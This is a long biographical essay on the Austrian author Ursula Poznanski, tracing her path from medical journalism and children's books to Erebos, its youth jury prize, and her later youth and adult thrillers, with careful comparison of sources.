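# Ursula Poznanski: from medical journalist in Vienna to bestselling thriller author

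## Vienna, medical journalism and the first children's books, 1968 to 2009

Ursula Poznanski (born in Vienna on 30 October 1968) is an Austrian novelist who writes thrillers for teenagers and adults. She became widely known in 2010 with *Erebos*, a thriller for teenagers about a computer game that gives its players tasks in the real world. The festival organiser 4GAMECHANGERS says in *Ursula Poznanski* that her books have a German circulation of more than four million copies. Her literary agency, AVA international, says in a profile also titled *Ursula Poznanski* that they have appeared in over 33 countries.

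Poznanski was 41 when *Erebos* came out. By then she had spent about ten years at university without taking a degree, worked in medical publishing and written seven children's books. Most short biographies of her cover this period only briefly, and some contain errors about it.

### Childhood and university

Poznanski grew up in Perchtoldsdorf, a small town outside Vienna. Her family also had a sort of holiday house in the Waldviertel, a wooded region of Lower Austria, in a remote spot at the edge of the forest. She described it to Christine Lötscher in an interview for *Spannung!* (2012), an issue of Buch&Maus, a Swiss magazine on children's and youth media. The forest seemed endless to her then. At night she would lie in bed with her eyes open for minutes, waiting for outlines to appear in the dark, but none did. She later used that darkness in *Saeculum* (2011), her second youth thriller.

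Poznanski told her Dutch publisher, in Lemniscaat's *Ursula Poznanski*, that she found out she wanted to be an author only once she already was one.

At the University of Vienna she took courses in Japanese studies, journalism, law and theatre studies. The children's and youth publisher Loewe, which has published her youth thrillers since 2010, jokes in *Ursula Poznanski*, its English list of her titles, that she spent ten years on "all sorts of subjects" before "abandoning all hope of getting a degree". Ten years is about right, since an Austrian pupil of her age would normally have left school in 1987 and she started her first job in publishing in 1996.

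In *Ursula Poznanski*, a volume of essays on using her books in the classroom, Lison and Standke (2025) write that she also took walk-on parts at the Vienna State Opera. They say she turned to journalism "after her studies", which readers could easily take to mean that she finished them. In *Handbuch der österreichischen Kinder- und Jugendbuchautorinnen*, a reference work on Austrian women who write for children and young people, Blumesberger (2014) is more exact and says only that she began to study.

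### The medical press

In 1996 Poznanski joined a medical publishing house as an editor. Blumesberger describes her as a journalist for medical magazines, so she seems to have written as well as edited. Neither Blumesberger nor Loewe names the publishing house, the magazines or the subjects she covered, and it is unclear whether she wrote for doctors or for patients. She returned to medicine in her fiction, most directly in *Thalamus* (2018), a youth thriller about brain research.

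It is unclear how long Poznanski worked as a journalist. Her agency, AVA international, and her publisher, Loewe, both write that she was a medical journalist and began writing for children after her son was born, but neither says when she left journalism. Most readers will assume that she left when he was born, in about 2000, after some four years.

Blumesberger's entry suggests a later date. It lists Poznanski as "journalist and author of books for children and young people", citing correspondence with Poznanski dated 20 February 2004. By then her son was about four and her first children's book was already out. If Poznanski was still presenting herself as a journalist that February, the two careers overlapped by several years. Lison and Standke write that she worked in medical journalism for "etliche Jahre" (quite a few years), which also fits a longer period slightly better than four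 years, though they place those years before she began writing books.

This evidence is ambiguous because Blumesberger's line about the magazines has no finite verb and could mean "works" or "worked". She uses the same verbless form for Elfriede Prskawetz, a primary-school head born in 1928 who must have retired long before 2004. The handbook also appeared ten years after the correspondence, with Poznanski's later novels added to the entry, so it is hard to tell which parts date from 2004.

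The later date still looks better supported. Blumesberger is the only one of these writers who cites an exchange with Poznanski from the period itself, and nothing in the publishers' versions contradicts her. The later date is also more likely in practice, since a couple of picture books from a small press would seldom replace a salary. Poznanski probably kept working as a journalist until at least early 2004, alongside her first books. No source gives the year she stopped.

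### A losing script and a lucky manuscript

In 2000, after the birth of her son, Poznanski entered a romantic comedy in a scriptwriting competition held by the Austrian Broadcasting Corporation. The script, her first known attempt at fiction, did not win.

Poznanski next sent publishers a text for young children, and in 2001 Dachs, a small children's publisher in Vienna, accepted it. She told Lemniscaat that she simply tried it and it worked, and that she was lucky the publisher took her manuscript from the pile of submissions. Dachs published the book in 2003 as *Buchstabendschungel* ("Letter Jungle"), with pictures by Jens Rassmus. Poznanski was then in her mid-thirties, and Lison and Standke say that she came to writing relatively late.

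The story is a spelling game. After a storm in the jungle, a little monkey collects a heap of brightly coloured, oddly shaped things. A clever parrot recognises them as letters and supposes that somebody must have lost them. The two then meet a series of animals whose names are missing letters. The "Iger" needs a T to be a tiger again, the "Lange" ("long one") needs S, C and H to turn back into a snake (*Schlange*), and the "Ledermaus" ("leather mouse") needs an F to be a bat (*Fledermaus*). A child who is just learning to read can solve each case before the monkey does. Most of the jokes work only in German, so a translator would have to invent new animals.

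Blumesberger records a fourth edition of *Buchstabendschungel* from the publisher Sauerländer in 2007, three years before *Erebos*. Loewe later reissued the book for children from five, with new pictures by SaBine Büchner. Loewe Verlag's *Buchstaben-Dschungel*, the publisher's page for that edition, lists its fifth printing. The press comments Loewe chose for the page are all friendly, including one from the website Kinderbuchlesen.de, whose reviewer praised the book in a string of adjectives running through the alphabet. In a chapter of Lison and Standke's volume, Kirsten Kumschlies looks at how beginning readers in primary school can learn both language and literature from *Buchstabendschungel* and its companion book about numbers, *Zahlen Allerlei*.

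### The princess and the other children's books

Poznanski wrote a book a year for most of the decade, and two in 2006. The details of the first editions below come from Blumesberger, and the dates of the Loewe editions come from Lison and Standke.

| Book | First publisher | Later Loewe edition |
|---|---|---|
| *Buchstabendschungel* | Dachs, 2003 | 2019 |
| *All diese Zahlen* ("All These Numbers") | Dachs, 2004 | apparently *Zahlen Allerlei*, 2022 |
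| *Die allerbeste Prinzessin* ("The Very Best Princess") | Dachs, 2005 | 2018 |
| *Redaktion Tintenklecks* ("The Inkblot Newsroom"), two volumes | Dachs, 2006 | none in Loewe's list |
| *Pauline Pechfee* ("Pauline the Flop-Fairy") | Residenz, 2007 | yes, for children from four |
| *Spanier küssen anders* ("Spaniards Kiss Differently") | G&G, 2008 | none in Loewe's list |

Residenz published her eighth children's book, *Theo Piratenkönig* ("Theo the Pirate King"), in 2010, the same year *Erebos* came out. She also wrote for four anthologies between 2003 and 2008, two of them collections of spooky stories published by Dachs.

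Poznanski won her first prize in 2005, two years after her first publication, when *Die allerbeste Prinzessin* received the City of Vienna's award for children's and youth books. Loewe markets its edition, which has drawings and collages by Sybille Hein, as a funny picture book for children aged four and up.

Lisa Ingermann, who examines this edition in Lison and Standke's volume, is more critical of it. She grants that at first sight the book is a refreshing update of the fairy tale, a popular genre that many adults distrust. She then reads the words and pictures together, asking how far the book fits the usual definitions of a fairy tale and how it handles gender. She finds that Poznanski tries to break with some of the genre's conventions and to show an emancipated kind of woman, but still repeats gender stereotypes. She also thinks the book appeals mainly to girls, whereas Loewe's description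 doesn't distinguish between girls and boys.

Ingermann still suggests that teachers read the book with children, to teach them to notice and question gender norms. This is a reasonable use of the book's weakness, though it is more modest praise than the prize. The two judgements are twenty years apart, and a princess who seemed modern in 2005 may look less modern now.

The other titles are harder to judge because few critics have written about them. The two *Redaktion Tintenklecks* books are subtitled "The Secret of the 67 Blackmail Letters" and "The Mysterious Grave", so Poznanski was apparently writing newsroom mysteries for children four years before her first thriller. *Pauline Pechfee*, which Friederike Rave illustrated for Residenz, is about a fairy prone to bad luck (*Pech*); Loewe now presents it as a book about believing in oneself. *Spanier küssen anders* seems, from its title,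 to be for readers well past picture-book age.

In a statement that Blumesberger reprints, Poznanski said that an author has the same tasks when writing for children as when writing for adults. She thought there was no excuse, whatever the readers' age, for hackneyed and predictable "plastic stories", which she said leave the same queasy feeling in the head that fast food leaves in the stomach.

### The "debut" that came eighth

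Loewe's publicity has since largely disregarded these books. Loewe calls *Erebos* "her first book" in its English list of her titles, although the same list includes *Letter Jungle*. The author note on its page for *Buchstaben-Dschungel*, her actual first book, also describes *Erebos* as her debut. AVA international more carefully calls it her "debut young adult novel", which is correct unless one counts *Spanier küssen anders*. But the agency also says she has published successful thrillers "since 2003", when the book she published that year was a story about a monkey who finds the alphabet.

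The slip is probably innocent, since *Erebos* was the first of her books that Loewe published, and a publisher's author note is meant to sell the books that people have heard of. Lison and Standke also remark that her picture books and early readers seem to be less well known. But specialists in children's books still remembered them. Lötscher began a 2012 interview for Buch&Maus by saying that readers had long known Poznanski as the author of children's books like *Pauline Pechfee*, and asked how such a writer had come to thrillers.

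### The fantasy series

Poznanski said she had originally set out to write fantasy for teenagers, not a thriller. While her children's books were appearing, she finished the first volume of a planned four-part series. It was classic fantasy, with characters who cross from one world into another, a setting modelled on the Middle Ages, and magic.

After finishing that volume, she looked for a literary agency. She told Lötscher that the reactions were positive, but she was advised that nobody wanted this sort of fantasy just then. Enthusiasm for *Twilight*, Stephenie Meyer's American series about a girl in love with a vampire, was at its height, and every publisher wanted vampire romances. The German editions of *Twilight* came out between 2006 and 2009, so her search probably dates from around those years.

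Poznanski says that agencies turned the novel down, more because of what publishers were buying than because of its quality. Accounts of her career usually place the rejection later, with publishers. She had a finished novel and ideas for three more volumes, but no market for any of them. She also had a vague idea about a computer game, which the agency preferred.

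## Writing and publishing Erebos, and the youth jury award, 2010 to 2012

Poznanski later told Lemniscaat that she no longer knew exactly how the computer-game idea had come to her. She remembered carrying it around for a long time, at first only as "a book about an evil game". The rest came bit by bit, as she wondered what would happen if a game forced its way into its players' real lives.

Poznanski gave a slightly different account in a 2012 letter to North American readers, saying she had wanted from the start to write about "world-changing", by which she meant opening a door or stepping through a portal into another world. The two accounts fit together fairly well, since her unsold fantasy novel had also moved between worlds and the game in *Erebos* is full of elves, gnomes and goblins. She seems to have kept much of what she liked about fantasy and put it into a computer game.

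She had never played such a game. In an interview that Loewe Verlag (2019) printed in a sales folder for the sequel, she said she had done her research at her computer, mostly on blogs and on websites about addiction. She made up the game, using the characters, quests and invented realm that role-playing games usually have.

### The workshops in Wolfenbüttel

Poznanski discussed and drafted her first ideas for the book in seminars run by Olaf Kutzmutz at the Bundesakademie für Kulturelle Bildung, a training academy for people who work in the arts, in Wolfenbüttel, northern Germany. Lison and Standke write that the project that influenced her most in this period was a writing seminar led by the novelist Andreas Eschbach and by Klaus N. Frick, chief editor of the long-running German science-fiction series *Perry Rhodan*. Participants had 44 hours to develop a plot that was ready for publication.

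It is unclear whether the plot of *Erebos* came out of those 44 hours, but an exercise of this kind would probably have helped, because the novel would be hard to improvise chapter by chapter. The players' errands look unconnected until late in the book, and the game's landscape turns out to be a disguised map of London.

Kutzmutz later wrote about the novel for Lison and Standke's volume, in a chapter whose title means "Arranging letters in the best possible way". According to Lison and Standke, he treats *Erebos* as the turning point between Poznanski's beginnings and her later books, and asks how she got "from good to better writing". He examines how the opening affects readers, how she builds her characters and how the novel is structured dramatically. Because he taught her, he is a well-informed judge of her craft but hardly a detached one.

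Her own remarks suggest she thinks about craft in much the same way. She told Lemniscaat that she plays a game with the reader, who may or may not spot her hints, and that she thinks a lot about whether she can lay a false trail. She told Loewe Verlag that teenagers give up on a book much sooner than adults do and won't struggle through the first 20 pages hoping it will get better.

Wulf Dorn, who became a thriller writer, also took part in the 44-hour project. His acquaintance with Poznanski led to further workshops at the academy, where she was one of the teachers. According to Lison and Standke, she was still teaching suspense writing there when their book came out in 2025.

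### The story

At a London school, pupils are secretly passing round DVDs of a computer game called Erebos. Those who have a copy come to school exhausted, miss basketball training and refuse to talk about it. Nick Dunmore, who is sixteen, popular and reasonably good at school, is curious about the game and a little hurt that his friend Colin no longer has time for him. Then he gets a copy himself. Players must always play alone and may tell nobody about the game, and anyone who breaks a rule or fails a task is out for good. Nick plays as a dark elf called Sarius and is soon addicted. Some of his tasks are in the real world, such as photographing a couple in an underground car park and carrying a box from one place to another without knowing what is in it.

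Then the game orders him to kill his English teacher, Mr Watson. Nick can't do it, and the game throws him out. His best friend, Jamie, has a serious accident after somebody tampers with the brakes of his bicycle. Somebody also pushes Nick in front of an underground train, but other passengers save him. With Emily, the girl he is in love with, and Victor, an eccentric computer expert, Nick works out that the game has been preparing a few chosen players to commit a murder. The fortress of Ortolan, the players' great enemy in the game, stands for an office building in central London, and the three friends reach it just in time.

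The game runs without any human operator. Loewe Verlag's *Erebos*, an English page for foreign publishers, describes it as an apparently intelligent program that knows its players' fears and wishes and decides when they may take a break. A figure called the Dead Man greets each newcomer and reacts at once to whatever the player does. His name is a clue to the game's dead creator, a brilliant developer whose competitors betrayed and ruined him. He built Erebos to destroy them and then killed himself, leaving his son Adrian, who was forbidden to play, to hand out the first copies. Loewe Verlag conceded in 2019 that a game with such fast reactions and such perfect simulation was "technically not possible (yet?)".

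The episode with the teacher, Mr Watson, shows how the program controls people. While Nick obeys, he advances quickly. When the game tells him to put pills in Mr Watson's tea, he throws them into a bin and assumes that nobody will know. But the game has assigned another player to watch him, so it finds out and expels him. The one-chance rule makes the expulsion permanent. The program uses its players to observe and act for it in London, and most of them know only about their own small errand.

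Loewe's summaries differ slightly on this order. The synopsis in the 2019 folder mentions sleeping pills, while the publisher's advertising says that Nick must kill someone. Schweitzer Online's *Erebos in Einfacher Sprache* quotes shortened text from a plain-language edition, in which the game directs Nick to a small bottle hidden in a school toilet.

Poznanski opens the novel with a short monologue by the unnamed maker of the game, without revealing that he is dead. In Loewe's English version (Poznanski, 2010, *Sample translation of "Erebos"*), he says he feeds his plans with darkness and that "bait has to be beautiful" if the prey is to miss the hook. The story then follows Nick, with the London scenes in the past tense and the game scenes in the present. His first session in the game lasts about forty pages, until his mother interrupts and the noises she makes mix with what is happening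 on the screen.

### Publication and first reviews

Loewe published *Erebos* on 15 January 2010 as a paperback of nearly 500 pages. Loewe recommended it for readers from age 12, the organisers of the Deutscher Jugendliteraturpreis from 13, and the Dutch publisher from 15.

The bookseller Schweitzer Online's page for *Erebos* includes extracts from German reviews. Tilman Spreckelsen wrote in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* that the book's subject was topical and its underlying conflicts timeless. In *Eselsohr*, a magazine about children's books, Johannes Rüster called it a page-turner in the best sense and thought readers would sink into the story as Nick sinks into his game. Susanne Vollberg recommended it to parents baffled by children glued to a computer. A review on the console gaming website play³ called it a fine suspense novel. These extracts were chosen to sell the book, so they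 are weak evidence of whether anybody disliked it.

Reviewers disagreed about what kind of book *Erebos* is. The women's magazine *Brigitte* called it a gripping novel about the dangers of virtual worlds, and the bookseller's description also stresses addiction. But a *Süddeutsche Zeitung* review quoted by Loewe Verlag praised Poznanski for conveying the fascination of computer games without demonising them or lecturing. The second reading seems closer to the novel. Nick isn't lonely or unhappy, and he plays because the game is very good. Helen's story is harsher. She is a classmate who identifies completely with her character in the game, is among those chosen for the final task, and needs psychiatric treatment at the end. Loewe Verlag notes that many of the other players were lonely or bullied before they started.

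Poznanski tends to talk more about manipulation than about games. She told Loewe Verlag that people face it in every part of life, including in what they are supposed to find beautiful. On that view, the game is a convenient way to show someone being manipulated through a series of small requests.

### The youth jury award

A group of young reviewers in Göttingen made *Erebos* their book of the month in March 2010, and later that year it won the Ulmer Unke, a prize for young people's books from the city of Ulm. In 2011 it won three smaller prizes, including one from the youth-book jury in Moers, and was shortlisted for several others. In October 2011 it won the youth jury award of the German Youth Literature Prize, which publishers still mention on their covers and websites.

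Germany's family ministry has funded the Deutscher Jugendliteraturpreis since 1956, and an association called the Arbeitskreis für Jugendliteratur organises it. The prize has two juries. One, made up of nine adult critics, considered 587 books in 2011 and gave prizes for picture books, children's books, youth books and non-fiction, according to the association's *Deutscher Jugendliteraturpreis Nominierungen 2011* (2011). The prize in each category was worth 8,000 euros.

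The youth jury, which dates from 2003, gives its own award. In 2011 it consisted of six reading clubs in Germany. Two were at schools, in Bamberg and Göppingen, and three at public libraries, in Beckum, Leipzig and the Berlin district of Spandau. The sixth, in Lübeck, belonged to the association Bücherpiraten ("Book Pirates"). Together the clubs examined more than 220 new books from 2010 and nominated six.

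The competition was strong, and four of the other five books were translations:

- *Margos Spuren* (*Paper Towns*) by the American novelist John Green, about a boy who follows the clues left by a girl who has vanished.
- *Nichts* (*Nothing*) by the Danish writer Janne Teller, in which a school class sacrifices more and more precious things to prove that life has meaning.
- *Numbers* by Rachel Ward, from England, whose heroine sees the date of people's deaths in their eyes.
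- *Wenn du stirbst, zieht dein ganzes Leben an dir vorbei, sagen sie* (*Before I Fall*) by the American Lauren Oliver, about a girl who lives through the day of her death seven times.
- *Freak City* by Kathrin Schrocke, the only other nominee written in German, about a boy who falls in love with a deaf girl.

The young jurors wrote that the reader follows Nick and sees how easily a game can manipulate a person and fundamentally change them. They called the plotting brilliant and rich in detail, and thought the book left readers asking how far they would go for a game themselves. They wrote this for the nomination in the spring, so it doesn't explain why they preferred *Erebos* to the other five nominees.

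The ministry was due to present the prizes at the Frankfurt Book Fair on 14 October. Poznanski told Loewe Verlag that she hadn't expected to win and was "completely shocked", in a good way. She was most pleased that young people had chosen the book. She told Lemniscaat that they, not adults, were her audience.

Many later descriptions leave out the youth jury. Loewe Verlag's page for its 2022 edition of *Erebos* names the award correctly, but its paperback page says only that the book won the Deutscher Jugendliteraturpreis, as do Lison and Standke. This is incomplete rather than false, since the youth jury award is part of the prize. But most people who read it will think of the critics' award for the best youth book, and the critics did not nominate *Erebos*. BMFSFJ's *Nominierungen der Kritikerjury* (2011), the family ministry's list for that year, has six other titles in the youth-book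 category, including Wolfgang Herrndorf's *Tschick*. No book appears on both juries' lists of novels for teenagers.

### Sales and schools

Loewe Verlag's page for the third volume, *Erebos (Vol. 3)*, which came out in August 2025, puts sales of *Erebos* at over one million copies. That figure is probably low by now, because Loewe was already claiming a million copies on the German market in August 2019 and the book has kept selling. Loewe's German page for the paperback, *Erebos*, lists its 21st printing. All these numbers come from the publisher. If they and the figure of four million for all her books in German are roughly right, *Erebos* alone may account for about a quarter of her sales.

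Some of those copies went to schools. The prize may have helped, as the Arbeitskreis für Jugendliteratur held one-day seminars in 2011 to show teachers and librarians how to work with the nominated books. In January 2018 the educational publisher Raabe brought out a teaching unit on *Erebos* for German lessons. The website meinUnterricht offers material for school years 8 and 9, when pupils are about 13 to 15, on how the novel moves between reality and the game. A plain-language edition for people who find reading hard came out in February 2020, with 136 pages compared with 488 in the original.

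University specialists in teaching literature have also written about the book, and four essays in Lison and Standke's volume discuss using it in class. Johannes Krause writes about its virtual world, and Thomas Küpper about what counts as normal in the game. Johannes Thiele tries out artificial intelligence as a classroom tool for producing text, pictures and music about the novel. Yvonne Hörmann offers a method for helping pupils understand the text.

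Teachers probably chose Erebos because, although it is long, its subject appeals to pupils who would rather play than read, and the question the young jurors raised makes for a good class discussion. Poznanski told Lemniscaat that she is proudest when she hears that young people who disliked books came to enjoy reading through hers.

### Translations and the English edition

Nobody seems to have an exact count of the *Erebos* translations. In 2019 Loewe Verlag gave 34 languages both for *Erebos* and for Poznanski's work as a whole, so the number may cover all her books. Schweitzer Online gives "more than thirty" for *Erebos*. Lemniscaat gives 22, which may be out of date, although its interview marked the Dutch edition of the sequel and so can hardly be older than Loewe's figure. The safest estimate is between 22 and 34 languages, a large number for a German-language youth thriller.

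The Dutch translation of *Erebos*, by Esther Ottens, came out in 2011. In an overview of current German-language children's books, the Goethe-Institut, Germany's cultural institute, describes Poznanski and Cornelia Funke, the author of *Inkheart*, as very successful abroad. It adds that neither is typical of the German tradition, which is mainly realistic.

The Canadian publisher Annick Press released Judith Pattinson's English translation in Canada and the United States in February 2012. *Erebos* (2012), a review in the American book-trade magazine Publishers Weekly, called the novel a "stunning thriller" and a believable portrayal of how seductive gaming can be. The reviewer found elements of science fiction, mystery and ghost story in it, and thought the game so complex "that it might even be alive". Kirkus, another American review service, praised the novel's "thoroughly credible gaming",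 though Poznanski had no gaming experience.

The promotional page with Poznanski's letter to readers listed the book as "YA fantasy", so it still presented her as a fantasy author.

In the same letter, Poznanski wrote that *Erebos* had made her a full-time author. The author note that the Arbeitskreis für Jugendliteratur printed in 2011 still lists her as an editor at a specialist medical publisher, but such notes are often a year or two old, so she may already have left by then. Together, the letter and the note suggest that she kept a job in medical publishing until about the time *Erebos* came out, and gave it up at some point between 2010 and early 2012. If so, she wrote all her children's books, and probably *Erebos*, alongside other work.

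## Two readerships: youth thrillers and crime novels for adults, 2011 to 2018

In the eight years after *Erebos*, Poznanski published 15 novels. Eight were for teenagers and came out with Loewe. The other seven were thrillers for adults and came out with Wunderlich, an imprint of the German publisher Rowohlt.

In *Ursula Poznanski über »Böses Licht« und das Schreiben für Erwachsene und Jugendliche*, a conversation recorded on stage at the Leipzig Book Fair, Tischer (2023) introduces Poznanski as someone who writes two bestsellers a year, one for young readers and one for adults. Her publication dates mostly fit this description.

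| Year | For teenagers (Loewe) | For adults (Wunderlich) |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | *Saeculum* | none |
| 2012 | *Die Verratenen* ("The Betrayed") | *Fünf* ("Five") |
| 2013 | *Die Verschworenen* ("The Conspirators") | *Blinde Vögel* ("Blind Birds") |
| 2014 | *Die Vernichteten* ("The Annihilated") | none |
| 2015 | *Layers* | *Stimmen* ("Voices"); *Fremd* ("Foreign"), with Arno Strobel |
| 2016 | *Elanus* | *Anonym* ("Anonymous"), with Arno Strobel |
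| 2017 | *Aquila* | *Schatten* ("Shadows") |
| 2018 | *Thalamus* | *Invisible*, with Arno Strobel |

Loewe published a new book by Poznanski every year, at least three of them in August. Her adult books appeared less regularly, with none in 2014 and two in 2015, and she wrote three of the seven with another writer.

Her second career began around the time she gave up her job in medical publishing. Writing full-time probably let her produce a second book each year, and losing her salary may have made that attractive. She doesn't make the work sound glamorous. Lison and Standke quote the title she would give a book about her life as an author: "Sitzen, denken, tippen" (sitting, thinking, typing).

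### Saeculum, Eleria, Layers and Aquila

*Saeculum* is about another game that turns serious. Bastian, a 20-year-old medical student from Cologne, joins a group who want to spend a week living as people did in the Middle Ages, on remote land near Wieselburg in Austria. The land is supposedly cursed. Members of the group start to disappear, the food runs out, and the others have to fight for their lives. Poznanski had already used a medieval setting in her unsold fantasy novel, and *Saeculum* uses one without magic. The audiobook took third place on a monthly critics' list in January 2012, and the organisers of the Austrian state prize for children's and youth literature included the novel in that year's collection of selected books.

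The Eleria trilogy is set further from the present, after a catastrophe, in a world of clans and people who live in spheres. According to the bookseller Bookbot's summary of the last volume, *Die Vernichteten*, the heroine Ria now knows why the league of spheres wanted to kill her and sets out to save both groups. In a chapter for Lison and Standke, Ines Heiser asks whether Ria is a sister of Katniss and a cousin of Tris, the heroines of the American series *The Hunger Games* and *Divergent*. The comparison is an obvious one, since dystopian trilogies with teenage heroines were selling very well in 2012. A few years earlier, agencies had turned down Poznanski's planned fantasy series because publishers wanted vampires, but Eleria suited the market.

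*Layers* has the most in common with *Erebos*. Dorian, who has lived on the streets since he ran away from an abusive father, wakes up next to a dead man, with a knife in his hand and no memory of the night. Two strangers take him to the villa of Raoul Bornheim, a rich businessman who rescues street children. The young residents may not use the internet or leave the grounds alone. Dorian has to deliver packages to senior people in industry, the media and the courts, and he may say only "This is the second delivery". When one of them refuses a package, Dorian opens it and finds a pair of glasses that lay secret information over whatever the wearer is looking at.

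The glasses can also show things that aren't there, such as Stella, the girl Dorian loves, hanging from a bridge. Dorian becomes convinced that Bornheim means to blow up his own followers at a gala, and shoots him to stop it. Bornheim survives and offers him a better job. New Books in German's *Layers*, a recommendation written for publishers abroad, calls the novel a "perfectly executed sci-fi thriller". As in *Erebos*, someone gives young people small errands and hides their purpose. But Bornheim is alive and can be charming in person. He gains power over homeless teenagers by offering them a bed, which is a more ordinary method than a computer game that reads minds.

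*Layers* won its main prize, the Hansjörg-Martin-Preis, in 2016. The Syndikat, an association of German-language crime writers, gives the award for crime fiction for young readers, and Loewe Verlag's foreign rights page for the novel describes it as the prize for the best youth thriller. The most important prize for *Erebos* had come from teenagers rather than fellow crime writers. *Layers* was also on the 2015 shortlist of a young readers' jury in Austria.

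*Aquila* also begins with missing memories. Nika, a 19-year-old exchange student in Siena, can't remember the last three days. She learns that her flatmate Jenny is dead and that she herself is under suspicion. She has lost her passport and considers ringing her parents from a phone box, but then imagines what her stepfather would say and decides to manage without them.

Meinitzer (2021) compares six of the youth thrillers in *Im Untergrund*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, and finds a good deal of family trouble like Nika's. Bastian's father, a well-known doctor, is pushing him to become one too, and Nick's father in *Erebos* also wants his son to be a doctor. Family trouble also helps the plot, because a teenager with sensible parents would probably call them early on, which would end the thriller. Poznanski's heroes are between 17 and 20 and solve the crimes with the help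 of friends.

Meinitzer focuses on the underground scenes, in which the characters go down into cellars, caves, windowless passages and the London Underground and encounter death in some form. She argues that these experiences affect the characters' independence, self-esteem and confidence in their abilities. She chose the novels partly because important scenes take place underground, which makes the pattern look a little stronger than it is. But she left out only the Eleria books from this period, so the pattern can't be just a result of her selection. It is harder to show that the underground scenes help the characters grow up, since the heroes of youth novels usually do so anyway. Poznanski may have chosen these settings simply because she knows how frightening darkness is, as she remembers a forest from her childhood that was too dark to see anything in.

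### A drone and a rehabilitation clinic

Poznanski knew more or less exactly where the idea for *Elanus* had come from, though she couldn't remember the origin of *Erebos*. In Loewe Verlag's *3 Fragen an*, a short interview for the book's release, she said she had read an article about Amazon's plans to deliver parcels by drone, in America, she thought. According to the article, this was possible because Amazon could locate customers through their mobile phone numbers. She immediately thought of a drone that follows a phone's owner. The story around it, about a teenager named Jona, was "a whole different matter" and came later.

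Poznanski changed very little about the technology but added a person with a bad reason to use it. Readers need no technical explanation to see why it is frightening that a drone able to find a customer on a doorstep can also find somebody who doesn't want a visit. Lison and Standke write that her subjects seem to be one step ahead of technology, but in this case she was only slightly ahead, since a company was already planning the drones.

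*Thalamus*, published in August 2018, uses medicine in a similar way. After a serious motorcycle accident, 17-year-old Timo is recovering at the Markwaldhof, a remote rehabilitation clinic. The boy in the next bed is supposedly in a vegetative state with no hope of recovery, but at night he gets up, walks about, talks, and threatens to kill Timo if he tells anyone. Timo can't, because the accident has damaged the speech centre of his brain and he can't yet control his hands well enough to write. Then Timo notices that he has abilities and knowledge he shouldn't have.

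Loewe's advertising credits all this to Poznanski's years as a medical journalist. She was more cautious in Loewe Verlag's *Asking Ursula Poznanski* (2018), an interview in a sales flyer. Asked whether her old job had influenced the choice of setting, she said "Probably yes" and added that something medical always influences her novels, often without her noticing. The doctors' sons and would-be doctors' sons in her first two youth thrillers suggest that she was right.

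When Loewe asked whether she had consulted experts, Poznanski said she still had a few medical reference books at home. One of them had amazed her with how much was already possible or soon would be, but she wouldn't name it because the title would give too much away. She then made up a few things, "as usual". This was more like her preparation for *Erebos*, when she read about games at her desk, than like a journalist's reporting. Her training probably helped her most in knowing where to look and understanding what she found.

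It also shows in Timo's injuries. Head injuries can leave people able to think clearly but unable to speak or write, and such a patient suits a thriller well because he can witness a crime but can't report it. The title fits too. The thalamus filters signals from the senses and passes them on to the brain's cortex, so damage to it could plausibly change what a person perceives, though Timo's new abilities are science fiction.

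In a chapter for Lison and Standke, Lea Merle Bachmann studies the novel's medical discourse, its implications for medical ethics and the way it communicates risk. Newspaper critics also noticed the ethics, according to quotations in Loewe Verlag's press sheet, *Thalamus*. Tilman Spreckelsen of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* says the novel is essentially about the ambivalence of medical research, and Ulla Hanselmann of the *Stuttgarter Zeitung* thinks Poznanski turns brain research into suspense while still questioning it. The news magazine *Focus* calls the book a psychological thriller "at the level of medical research", and the magazine *schule* recommends it to conspiracy theorists.

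### Getting teenagers to read

Loewe also asked Poznanski how she reached teenagers, who are hard to persuade to read. She replied that more of them read anyway than people think, especially girls. She said the others have to be lured with bait (*ködern*), a method the maker of the game in *Erebos* also believes in.

To attract teenage readers, Poznanski relies on what she called the three pillars of her books: a subject that interests them, characters they want to follow, and a story that makes them want to know what is behind it all. She thought a good subject wouldn't help much if readers didn't care what the characters were thinking. Critics tend to write about her subjects, perhaps because drones and data glasses are easier to describe in a review than characters readers enjoy spending time with.

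She also argued for the value of reading at a time when, she said, many teenagers spend their free time on YouTube, computer games and television. In her view, readers make their own film, casting the parts and designing the locations, while the author only supplies the script. She thought this made reading far more intense than watching, and explained why so many people are disappointed by the film of a book they have read. The argument is appealing but a little one-sided, because the people who complain about a film are usually those who loved the book. She also didn't discuss whether people who play computer games do some creative work of their own, a surprising omission given that her novel *Erebos* is about a computer game.

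According to a flyer for *Thalamus*, Loewe planned a first printing of 120,000 copies and advertisements on more than 1,200 screens in railway stations, along with posters on the station floors. It expected more than 7.5 million people to see them. The flyer also put the number of languages Poznanski's work had been translated into at 36, but a year later Loewe gave it as 34.

### Beatrice Kaspary and Ursula Archer

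*Fünf*, Poznanski's first novel for adults, is about geocaching, a hobby in which people use GPS devices to find hidden boxes. A woman lies dead at the bottom of a rock face, and somebody has tattooed coordinates on her feet. They lead the Salzburg detective Beatrice Kaspary to a box containing a severed hand and a clue to the next place. More body parts and victims follow. The killer sends Kaspary taunting text messages, and she also has an exasperating ex-husband and a secret from her past. The three sets of coordinates on Penguin's page for the British edition, *Five*, all mark places within about 45 kilometres of the city of Salzburg.

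The English editions of *Five*, translated by Jamie Lee Searle, came out in 2014 under the names "Ursula P. Archer" in Britain and "Ursula Archer" in the United States. Neither publisher explained the pseudonym. An English name may have seemed easier to sell, and it also kept the book separate from *Erebos*, which had appeared in North America under Poznanski's real name two years earlier. Penguin's author note mentions the success of her first young adult novel without naming it. Young readers of *Erebos* were therefore unlikely to come across her adult crime novel by accident. In German, she used her own name for both kinds of book.

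American reviewers liked the plot. Publishers Weekly (2014) called *Five* a "riveting mystery" with a shocking climax. Kirkus Reviews (2014) found the plot inventive but was less taken with Beatrice and her colleague Florin Wenninger, who tend to go home at the end of the working day even as the murders continue. The reviewer thought Beatrice too fragile for a homicide detective and the translation stilted in places.

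In *Blinde Vögel*, Poznanski gives the same two detectives a case that begins with a strangled woman and a man who has been shot. The victims seem never to have had any contact. Beatrice searches for them online and discovers that both belonged to a Facebook poetry group, whose members post poems with atmospheric photographs. Two more Kaspary novels followed, *Stimmen* in 2015 and *Schatten* in 2017.

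### The books with Arno Strobel

Arno Strobel, born in Saarlouis in 1962, also came to thrillers from another job. He had studied computing and worked for many years at a large German bank in Luxembourg before his psychological thrillers became bestsellers. He and Poznanski published their first joint novel, *Fremd*, in October 2015, two months after *Layers*.

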